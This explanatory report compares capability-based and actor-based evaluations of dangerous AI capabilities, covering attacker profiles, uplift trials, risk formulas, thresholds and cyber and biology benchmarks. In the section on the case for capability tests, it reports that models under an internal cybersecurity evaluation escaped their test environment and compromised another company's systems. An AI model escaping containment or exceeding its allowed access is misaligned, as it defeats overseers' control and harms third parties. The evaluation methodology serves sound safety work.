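# Actor-based and capability-based evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

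## Two ways to ask whether an AI model is dangerous

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Evaluators can report what the model can do, whoever uses it (a capability-based evaluation), or what a specified attacker could achieve with it (an actor-based evaluation).

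Suppose a model answers hard laboratory questions better than specialists with doctorates, writes sound protocols, and can usually diagnose a failed experiment from a description. A capability-based evaluation would put this model at expert level or above. Suppose also that someone who has never worked in a laboratory gets access to the model, a bench, supplies and several weeks. The beginner gets correct answers but may still spoil the work through clumsy technique, or by not asking about an important detail that seemed trivial. An actor-based evaluation could therefore find that the model helped the beginner little or not at all, and both results would be accurate.

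Both halves of the example have real counterparts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions, on writing protocols and on laboratory troubleshooting. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether people completed a multistage task.

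The two labels are analytical, and few real evaluations fit cleanly under just one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws a similar contrast between capability-based and adversary-focused evaluations and argues for coupling them more tightly. A single study can support both actor-based and capability-based claims, so readers need to know which findings support which claims.

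### The basic terms

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might use a model to cause harm. Evaluators describe threat actors by their skills, resources and goals. A threat model describes who causes a harm, by what path, and where the AI model helps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) uses "threat profile" for much the same thing. A threat profile covers the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. One capability can appear in several profiles. For example, a criminal group and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently, and the institute treats those uses as distinct threats.

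Uplift is the improvement in an actor's performance or chance of success that comes from using the model. It only has a value relative to a baseline, meaning whatever the evaluator assumes the actor has without the model: the internet, say, or an earlier year's AI tools. The most direct way to measure uplift is a human uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing the result as a ratio:

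U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

If 10% of unaided participants finish a task and 30% of aided participants do, U is 3. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can compare it across tasks scored differently. However, it does not show the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 3% also gives a U of 3. If no unaided participant succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag that the model has made the task possible for people who previously could not do it.

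They also recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. This condition amounts to a capability-based evaluation inside an actor-based one.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools already pose. It is broader than uplift because it also depends on how many people might attempt the harm, how willing they are, and what other obstacles they face.

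Elicitation means the prompting, tools, computing power and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Many months after it appeared, researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

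"Novice" and "expert" describe an actor's prior skill, but neither word has a standard meaning. A novice may have a science degree in one study but not in another, so every use of either word needs its own definition.

Companies attach consequences to evaluation results in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies specifying the safeguards that particular model capabilities or risks trigger. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Aviation regulators, for example, set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, explains the preference for capability thresholds on practical grounds in *Thresholds for Frontier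 AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum regards risk thresholds as more directly linked to societal impact, but AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failure modes that make risk estimates workable in aviation. Capabilities are easier to measure and serve as an indirect proxy for risk.

### From a bare score to a specified attacker

Evaluations and thresholds differ in how much they fix about the attacker, and it helps to think of them as lying along a spectrum.

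A benchmark score on its own is at one end of the spectrum. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about the practical know-how that laboratory work requires. Its scores compare a model with other models or with human specialists. They don't depend on who might use the model, what equipment those people own or what they want.

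Some thresholds fall between the two approaches because they mention a notional user. OpenAI's safety framework refers to "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Amazon's refers to a "non-subject matter expert". Both phrases describe a kind of person without specifying that person's money, time, equipment or collaborators. Confusion is most likely with these thresholds because a company can write one about a person and then judge whether it has been met mainly by testing the model. Experts then use their judgment to decide whether capability-based evidence meets an actor-based threshold.

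An evaluation can narrow that gap by stating its assumptions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), from Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. It sets criteria for who counts as a non-expert participant and which attack scenarios are in scope, then tests whether access to the model significantly improves attack plans compared with public tools. It also distinguishes between helping to write a plan from scratch and helping to refine an existing one. By one of its metrics, the model gave expert-level instructions across the domains but material uplift only in the radiological one, so the quality of the instructions alone would have suggested a much broader risk.

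The most detailed descriptions of an attacker specify skill, time and budget. In its 2024 policy, the AI developer Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing power, and asked whether that person would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator can turn that description into a test by recruiting people at the stated level, keeping to the budget and stopping after three months. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has written similarly detailed profiles of attackers who might steal AI models from their developers. One is a single person proficient in information security with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000.

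Industry practice spans the same range. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts company assessments into three types. Relative capability assessments compare a new model's scores with those of a model the company already judged safe enough. Bottleneck assessments test for a particular skill whose absence, domain experts believe, currently holds attackers back. In threat simulations, people or models work through a substantial part of an attack scenario under controlled conditions. Developers often begin with relative capability assessments, which take less effort, and move to the others if these cannot rule out a problem, though the Forum notes that developers don't always follow this order in practice.

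Where an evaluation falls on the spectrum depends on more than its method. For example, evaluators might have an AI agent attack a simulated network. If they spend whatever it takes to get the best result, the test shows what the model is capable of. If they cap the spending at what a particular criminal group could afford, the same test begins to show what that group could do with the model.

### Where the two framings come from

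Attacker modelling is the older approach and comes from computer security. In *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998) first described possible adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk. They then matched those traits to a system's vulnerabilities, and reserved countermeasures for attacks that fitted some adversary's means and objectives. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) argued that "security" has no meaning without asking "Secure from whom?". The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, and the branches are ways to reach it, such as picking the lock, cutting the door or bribing the owner. The analyst then removes the branches that a particular attacker couldn't or wouldn't use. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, but bored graduate students usually won't resort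 to bribery or blackmail.

Security specialists later built catalogues of attacker behaviour from real incidents, including Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages, and the MITRE ATT&CK knowledge base. Zhang points out that these catalogues describe what known attackers have done, whereas someone evaluating an unreleased model has to reason about people who have not yet acted.

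Shevlane and colleagues set out the capability-based programme in a 2023 paper whose co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from offensive hacking to a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and urged developers to test for them during training and before release. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Under this rule, the assessment does not depend on who might misuse the model. ARC Evals, a non-profit team, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to spread copies of themselves before their wider release. Later in 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and the evaluation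 group METR published a framework of its own, which *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, credits with establishing criteria for unacceptable risk.

Both bodies of work are now old, and the models that ARC Evals tested are several generations behind. Shevlane and colleagues also took a broader view than their rule suggests. They wanted a portfolio of tests to cover as many threat models as possible, and noted that a user can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks.

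### The initial case for each

Developers can run the same capability test on every new model, and outsiders can compare the results. A large human study can take months to plan, run and analyse, and by then people may no longer be using the model that was tested. Capability tests also don't require a guess about who will attack, and a wrong guess could leave a whole class of attackers out of the analysis. This matters most for developers who release a model's weights, the files that anyone can then download, modify and run, because they cannot take the model back if an unforeseen user appears.

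The case is even stronger when a model needs little from its user, because the user's prior skill then matters much less. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Musheno, the models did much of this on their own.

Capability tests rely on more assumptions about the attacker than they seem to. Evaluators have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match that effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically manage. For example, Zhang notes that an evaluator can count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred, and that the right choice depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

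The argument for actor-based evaluation is that it measures something closer to harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. The rest can require materials, infrastructure or a means of distribution.

Musheno describes this as an actor's "distance to harm". In this picture, a gate marks the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, equipment, materials and personnel. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a beginner has few. AI adds some of the missing ones, and an evaluation should measure how much of the remaining distance it removes for each actor. The picture explains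 well why the same model can matter greatly to a trained team and hardly at all to a beginner. It is less helpful on substitution, because rungs on a ladder look interchangeable, but good advice cannot replace a material that the actor is unable to obtain.

The realism of actor-based tests has limits. Evaluators may lack the time, access or niche expertise of a real attacker, and they substitute safer tasks because a faithful imitation could be dangerous or unethical. A trial also gives its participants a goal, a laboratory and supplies, which removes obstacles a real attacker would face and can make the danger look greater than it is. A small trial can also miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues consider that the more serious mistake, and recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

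How much weight each framing deserves is therefore an empirical question, and it depends mainly on which one better predicts harm. Attackers might do more damage whenever models score higher on tests, or only when trials show that people like them gain from the help. It is also unclear why estimates of uplift differ so widely. Musheno cites both the laboratory trial that found no significant effect and a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Differences in the task, the participants, the model and the baseline could each explain part of that gap. Companies have to make release decisions before these questions are resolved, so another question is how they choose between the framings, both when they write their thresholds and when a model comes close to one.

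## How attackers are profiled and how risk models use the profiles

An actor-based evaluation needs a description of the attacker that is specific enough to test against. Estimating harm also requires such a description, because the estimate depends on how many attackers of each kind exist, how many would attempt an attack, and how much a model would improve their chances of success.

### Building a profile

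Zhang describes an attacker using six attributes that recur in earlier work on cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and a profile consists of one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters model weights | Goes beyond what the field thought possible |
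| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | About 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
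| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Purpose-built and self-controlled | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

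Technical sophistication here means skill with AI models, and prior domain knowledge means skill in the harmful field, such as microbiology or network intrusion. Infrastructure covers what the attacker already controls, and financial capacity covers what they could still buy.

Zhang drew the money and time tiers from records of past attackers. The lower money tiers are better supported than the higher ones, because the main source covers forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers combine two different measurements, as Zhang acknowledges. The terrorism data cover planning time before an attack, while the hacking data cover the days an intruder spends inside a network before someone notices. The hacking data therefore depend on the defenders as well as the intruder, since a short stay may only mean that the victim had good intrusion detection.

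Real attackers are often strong in one respect and weak in another. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, has training in microbiology, shares a university laboratory and has spent several months on the plan, but has less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. The researcher already knows the field, so a model would probably help more with planning and logistics than with facts. Calling this person "moderately capable" would hide that difference, which matters most to an evaluator.

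Assigning the tiers is harder than the table suggests. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own copy of a model, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the first tier. Before comparing studies by tier, evaluators would need to check that different people assign the same attacker to the same tiers.

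RAND's profiles of attackers who might steal AI models use a single scale instead, with five levels of operational capacity (OC):

- OC1: amateur attempts
- OC2: professional opportunistic efforts
- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats
- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

Each level combines headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. This makes the scale quick to use, but it works best when those resources rise together. Zhang's researcher, who is patient and well trained but has no money, fits no level well. The levels also classify operations rather than actors, because the same state agency can run a routine operation one month and a top-priority one the next. To apply the levels to actors, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray,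 Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines an OC3 actor as one that would perform OC3 operations at most.

The misuse guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, uses threat profiles that cover the whole path to harm as well as the actor. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from a team at Amazon, draws a further principle from the guidance, that evaluations should mimic the contexts in which people are expected to use the model. Zhang's six attributes give a fuller account of the actor within such a threat profile. They cover only the attacker's capacity, not what the attacker wants or how many such people there are.

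### From a profile to test conditions

Zhang's second example is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They can build workflows around AI models, have commercial attack tools and rented servers, and can spend between $50,000 and $1 million. But they know little about their particular targets, and they work on a timescale of a day to a week. An evaluator could turn this profile into a test.

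| Condition | What the test would allow |
|---|---|
| Prior training | Participants who can build software around AI models but have only basic knowledge of the systems they will attack |
| Time | Up to a week, in several continuous sessions, after a practice period |
| Budget | A fixed sum within the group's range, covering tools and computing power |
| Tools | Commercially available attack tools and rented servers, but no insider access |
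| Attempts | As many as the money and the week allow |

Zhang suggests a practice period because participants spend their first hours learning an unfamiliar test environment, and the evaluator would otherwise mistake their confusion for a limit of the model. Zhang also recommends completing for the model any subtasks that the attacker could already do unaided. Otherwise the model may fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't need its help.

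The number of attempts can greatly change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts and each attempt costs $500. Five attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 87%. The hundred would cost $50,000, which this group could afford. But the group may not get that many attempts against a real target, because each failure could alert the defenders. A test on a simulated network that resets after every failure can therefore overstate the attacker's chance of success.

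Zhang suggests a different test for the graduate researcher profile, in which people with doctoral or postdoctoral training are given planning tasks. Zhang recommends recruiting at this level because second-year undergraduates would be a poor stand-in for someone who already understands the science.

The threshold exceedance framework shows what such a conversion requires. Non-experts in the chemical and biological parts of the study had to have taken at least one college-level course in the subject but not completed a degree in it. Participants planned in the role of a lone attacker with $7,500 or, in the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000, and received about a page on that person's life and motives. The comparison group had ordinary internet search. More than 7,000 people received invitations and over 2,000 registered, but after vetting the study had 527 usable "red teams", its term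 for participants playing attackers.

Time was the least realistic condition. Participants had six hours in the first session, and those who revised a plan with the model's help had four more in a second. A real attacker might have weeks or months. The researchers therefore told the graders to accept brief notes where the participant could evidently have supplied more detail. This corrects for hurried writing, but not for the absence of ideas that participants would have had with more time.

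### The risk sum

Even a perfect test of one profile gives only that attacker's change in success. To estimate the model's overall effect, an analyst has to add up the effects across all types of attacker:

Added expected harm = the sum, over actor types, of (number of actors × chance of attempting × change in chance of success × severity)

The number of actors includes everyone of that type who could use the model. The chance of attempting is the share of them who would attempt an attack in the period under study. The change in the chance of success is uplift expressed as a difference instead of a ratio. Severity is the harm from one successful attack.

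This form of the sum is correct only if the model affects nothing but the chance of success. A model might also lead more people to try, let each of them try more often, or make a successful attack more damaging. In those cases, the analyst has to calculate the whole product with and without the model and take the difference.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and five experts each attempt the same kind of attack once, and that every successful attack does the same damage. "Novice" and "expert" here mean only people with the chances of success shown in the table. The AI model quadruples the novices' chance and raises the experts' by half.

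| Group | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Added expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.03 |
| 5 experts | 2% | 3% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 novices | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.30 |

With 1,000 novices, the experts account for more of the added risk, even though their uplift ratio is only 1.5 and the novices' is 4. The two groups contribute equally at about 1,667 novices, and with 10,000 the novices contribute more. Severity could reverse the order again. If the experts' attacks did ten times as much damage, their 0.05 successes would count as much as 0.5 novice successes, which is more than the 0.30 from the 10,000 novices.

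The example casts doubt on one common way of choosing whom to test. The threshold exceedance study excluded people with more expertise partly because they could already plan attacks without a model. The experts in the example could also attack already, yet they still account for more of the risk than the novices when the smaller number of novices is assumed. Excluding experts is reasonable when a company's threshold concerns non-experts, but the result then covers only the non-experts' share of the total risk.

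### Why the number of steps matters

The large gap between the novices' and the experts' chances of success may be realistic, because an attack usually takes several steps and small differences at each step multiply.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) presents a simple model of how an actor's power affects biological risk. An actor must pass several independent steps to get from intention to causing an event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The model implies that if an event did happen, a powerful actor would still probably be responsible. Weak actors can quickly become the likelier source when fewer steps are necessary. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors the most.

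A cruder version with invented numbers assumes 10,000 weak actors for every strong one. A strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step, and a weak actor has a 10% chance. Over five steps, the strong actor's chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The expected number of successes among all the weak actors is 10,000 × 0.1⁵, or 0.1, so a success is about six times as likely to come from the strong actor as from the weak ones. If an AI model reliably completes two of the steps for anyone who asks, three remain. The strong actor's chance of success then rises only to 73%, while the weak actors' expected successes rise to 10, making a success about fourteen times as likely to come from them.

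A model's high score on a step that most attackers already pass therefore changes the estimated risk little, but the same score on the hardest step could change it a great deal. Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because attackers who fail a step can sometimes go back, or pay someone else to do it.

In the extreme case, the model completes every step of the attack without the user's help. Everyone with access then has the same chance of success, and a test of the model alone measures that chance. If the other terms in the risk model stay fixed, a more capable model always means more expected harm, so evaluators can use capability scores to rank models by risk. Cyberattacks can come closer to this case than biological attacks, which still require someone to do physical work.

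Below that point, a capability score helps estimate only one term of the sum, the change in the chance of success, and the evaluator still has to judge how much of the capability each kind of attacker could use. The amount of harm also depends on how many people would try and what damage they would do, which the score does not measure. Those terms may change too, since an attack that needs no skill may attract people who would never otherwise have tried.

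### How quantitative models fill in the terms

Murray and colleagues, mostly from the risk-management organisation SaferAI or cybersecurity research, try to estimate the expected annual loss from cyberattacks in dollars. They define nine scenarios by attacker, target and method, ranging from phishing by OC1 hobbyists to espionage by OC5 states. They calculate the loss in each scenario from four factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts per actor per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

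The risk models start from a baseline in which AI gives attackers little or no help, based on past incidents and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they link each factor to an AI model's results on one of two benchmarks: Cybench, which contains 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. For example, an expert might estimate how many attempts a ransomware group would make each year if it had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine security experts made such estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. A computer simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total losses.

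In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The increase was not consistently larger for low-level or high-level attackers. None of the four factors dominated, so a study that measured only the chance of success would have missed part of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

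That caution is justified, partly because neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), which several of the scenarios depend on. The risk models also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and has complete access to its dangerous capabilities, either by getting round safeguards or by modifying a downloadable model. The estimates date from 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. The higher figures that Murray and colleagues give for a model able to solve every benchmark task are therefore probably more relevant now than their figures for 2025 systems.

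The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors and attempts, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human experts and often predicted less uplift in the quantities. Their narrower ranges are not evidence of greater accuracy, because nobody has observed the true values.

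Even when one group of experts agrees, another group may reach a different estimate, and a single panel would hide that difference. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop on a single term, the chance that an attacker succeeds in developing and deploying malware with a model's help. Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, nine attended, and seven stayed past the first hour. These seven worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged because each group had settled on a different line of reasoning.

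Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to combine such estimates with other evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a probability for each of its possible states, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Their example network models phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Its nodes include the threat actor's profile, the message's credibility, the AI model's command of language, and how often defences detect the attack.

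A two-node example with invented numbers shows what the actor node adds. Suppose that 80% of phishing attempts come from novices, who succeed 10% of the time, and 20% come from experts, who succeed 50% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 18%. If an AI model raises novices' success rate to 50% but doesn't help experts, the overall rate rises by 32 percentage points to 50%. If half the attempts came from experts, the same AI model would raise the overall rate by only 20 points. Analysts can also use the network to infer who was behind a successful attack. The probability that it was an expert is 56% without the AI model and 20% with it.

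Real data can supply some of these numbers. For the chance of success, Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of automated, personalised phishing messages, the same rate as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. For the number of attempts, they cite counts of phishing attacks, which rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. An analyst could not attribute the whole increase to AI, because other things also changed in those five years.

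Jackson and colleagues' more basic complaint is that existing company thresholds often leave unclear whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. Zhang's survey of company policies found similar gaps. A network would require a developer to specify the user's expertise, though the developer could still get it wrong. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data are scarce, that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand, and that someone has to keep revising the network's structure as attacks change.

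The threshold exceedance framework covers only the success term. Specialists rated every plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which plans the model had helped with. To count as material uplift, an improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. It also had to appear both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped revise one.

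When a measure is a probability, 10% of its range is ten percentage points. In the worked example above, the model raised the novices' chance by 0.003 points and the experts' by one point, so neither increase would have reached the minimum, however many attackers there were. A fixed minimum helps evaluators avoid mistaking noise for danger, but it can also lead them to dismiss small changes that matter when many people try or when each success is catastrophic.

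The framework also includes a reliability check, which compares raters' estimates for model-assisted plans with the success of past plots. Of 387 recorded chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, about 55% led to actual use, so the cut-off for successful delivery was set at 55%. Only three of 42 radiological plots did, which gives a cut-off of 7%. The radiological plans passed with a rating of 23%, and the chemical plans failed with 11%. But chemical plans rated at 50% would also have failed, even though that is more than twice the rating of the radiological plans that passed. The cut-offs show whether assisted plans look better than past attempts, not whether they are dangerous. The radiological cut-off is also very uncertain because it is based on only three successes.

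### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

None of these models is reliable enough to be a company's only basis for deciding whether to release an AI system. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

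To set a capability threshold, a company first states how much risk it will accept. For example, it may decide that the likelihood of criminals using the system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. It then builds a risk model that traces the paths from the system's capabilities to that damage. Finally, it sets the threshold at the capability level where the estimated risk, taking into account any safeguards, would pass the limit.

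To illustrate the last step with the invented numbers from the worked example, suppose the company will accept 0.04 additional expected successes a year. If only the five experts matter, each one's chance of success can rise by up to 0.8 percentage points, from 2% to 2.8%. If only the 1,000 novices matter, each one's chance can rise by up to 0.004 points. If both groups matter, the company has to divide the 0.04 between them. It then has to decide which model capabilities would cause those increases. No trial could detect a change of 0.004 points in the success rate of whole attacks, so that decision depends on expert judgement and tests of intermediate steps.

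Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why risk thresholds are worth the effort. Risk thresholds can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyber and biological threats. Companies that instead set capability thresholds separately for each domain may accept far more risk in one than in another without noticing. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder to decide, once a model is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. Considering likelihood can also show that a capability threshold is too strict, for instance because malicious actors have no access to the model or because society's defences have improved.

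They also insist that the limit refer to the absolute increase in risk. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths because heart attacks kill far more people. Similarly, between the novices and experts in the worked example, the group with the larger proportional increase added less risk when there were 1,000 novices.

The period over which the company counts harm also affects the result. Koessler and colleagues consider a limit based on twelve months, which would match the business cycle but could leave out a weapons programme that takes several years. The calculation would then exclude the slow, well-resourced attackers at the top of Zhang's time scale, even if the model helped them most.

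### Whether the inputs are only guesses

One objection to these models is that nobody knows how many people want to carry out such attacks or how many would go through with it. If those numbers are guesses, multiplying them by a careful measurement of uplift produces another guess. The experts' wide disagreement about quantities supports this objection. Koessler and colleagues call unreliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds and add that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce conveniently low risk estimates.

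The usual reply is that a capability threshold relies on the same guesses without stating them. A company that permits release below a certain capability has judged the harm at that level to be tolerable. That judgement can be correct only for some range of actor numbers, intentions and severities. In the worked example, a company that put novices ahead of experts would be assuming that there were more than about 1,667 novices for every five experts, even if nobody there had considered the number. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model.

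Although the guesses are unavoidable, writing them down won't necessarily lead to better decisions, because people may trust an explicit figure more than the evidence warrants. Capability thresholds also still have a practical advantage, because outsiders can repeat a capability test but not an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. These are good reasons to let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

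Many decisions don't require the uncertain numbers. If a company is comparing two models' effects on the same type of attacker, and neither model changes who attacks or how much damage they do, the number of actors, their willingness and the severity cancel out. Those terms matter when the company compares different types of attacker or measures total risk against a fixed limit. Even then, it can first calculate the number at which its decision would change. Judging whether there are more than 1,667 determined novices, for example, is easier than estimating how many there are. Disagreement among experts affects the decision only if their plausible estimates fall on both sides of that number. In that case, the company knows which fact it is missing, and it may have to ask a government, which holds the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they want.

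## Tests of the model alone

Most evidence about how much a model could help an attacker comes from tests in which nobody plays the attacker. Evaluators give the model a task, score its work, and compare the result with those of other models or human specialists. In biology, the most common tests are sets of automatically graded questions. Ho and Berg (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025) found that these sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

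### How the tests work

Many current biology questions present several statements and require the model to pick out all the true ones. The usual scoring rule gives no partial credit:

Accuracy = questions on which the model picks every true statement and no false ones ÷ all questions

This rule makes scores look low. In an invented example, a person who judges each of a question's five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get only 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵). To reach 50%, they would need to judge about 87% of the statements correctly.

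Other tests require written answers. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks, produced one called World-Class Biology, which has 96 questions on rare specialist knowledge. Graders check each answer against a list of points that it must or must not contain. In the least structured format, specialists talk to the model. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026. They found that it often gave high-level direction but withheld practical detail. They thought such answers would be of limited help to novices but might still benefit experienced actors. The test did not include any attackers, so this conclusion depends on the scientists' judgement of what each kind of person could do with the answers.

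In agent tasks, the model has tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps by itself. Cybersecurity evaluators run such tasks on cyber ranges, simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One range at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking this network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. Agent tasks in biology cover computer-based work, such as using specialist design software or writing code for a laboratory robot.

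### From scores to a capability level

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes how to use test scores to determine whether a model has reached a given level of capability in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025). The evaluator sorts tasks into difficulty levels, runs each task several times, and plots the success rate at each level against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a cut-off the evaluator chose in advance, such as 10%.

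For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results on tasks from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

With a cut-off of 10%, both models are at the "Hard" level, although Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. With a cut-off of 20%, Astra is still at "Hard" but Sol doesn't reach "Easy". At 35%, Astra passes at "Easy" and "Hard" but fails at "Medium", so the procedure gives no clear answer. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information. Sol's success rate also rose slightly from "Easy" to "Hard", so tasks that people expect to be harder are not always harder for a model.

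The choice of cut-off is partly a judgement about the attacker. A success rate of 10% may be enough for a criminal who can try a hundred companies, but not for someone with a single target.

Irregular then compares the AI model's capability levels with threat models. An attacker can often carry out the same attack in several ways, each requiring a different combination of capabilities, and the AI model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. For example, one route into a company's network might require "Medium" skill at both phishing and moving between machines, while another might replace the phishing with "Hard" skill at exploiting software flaws. A model that is poor at phishing could still pose the risk through the second route. The requirements also depend on the attacker, since a professional intruder may already have some of the skills.

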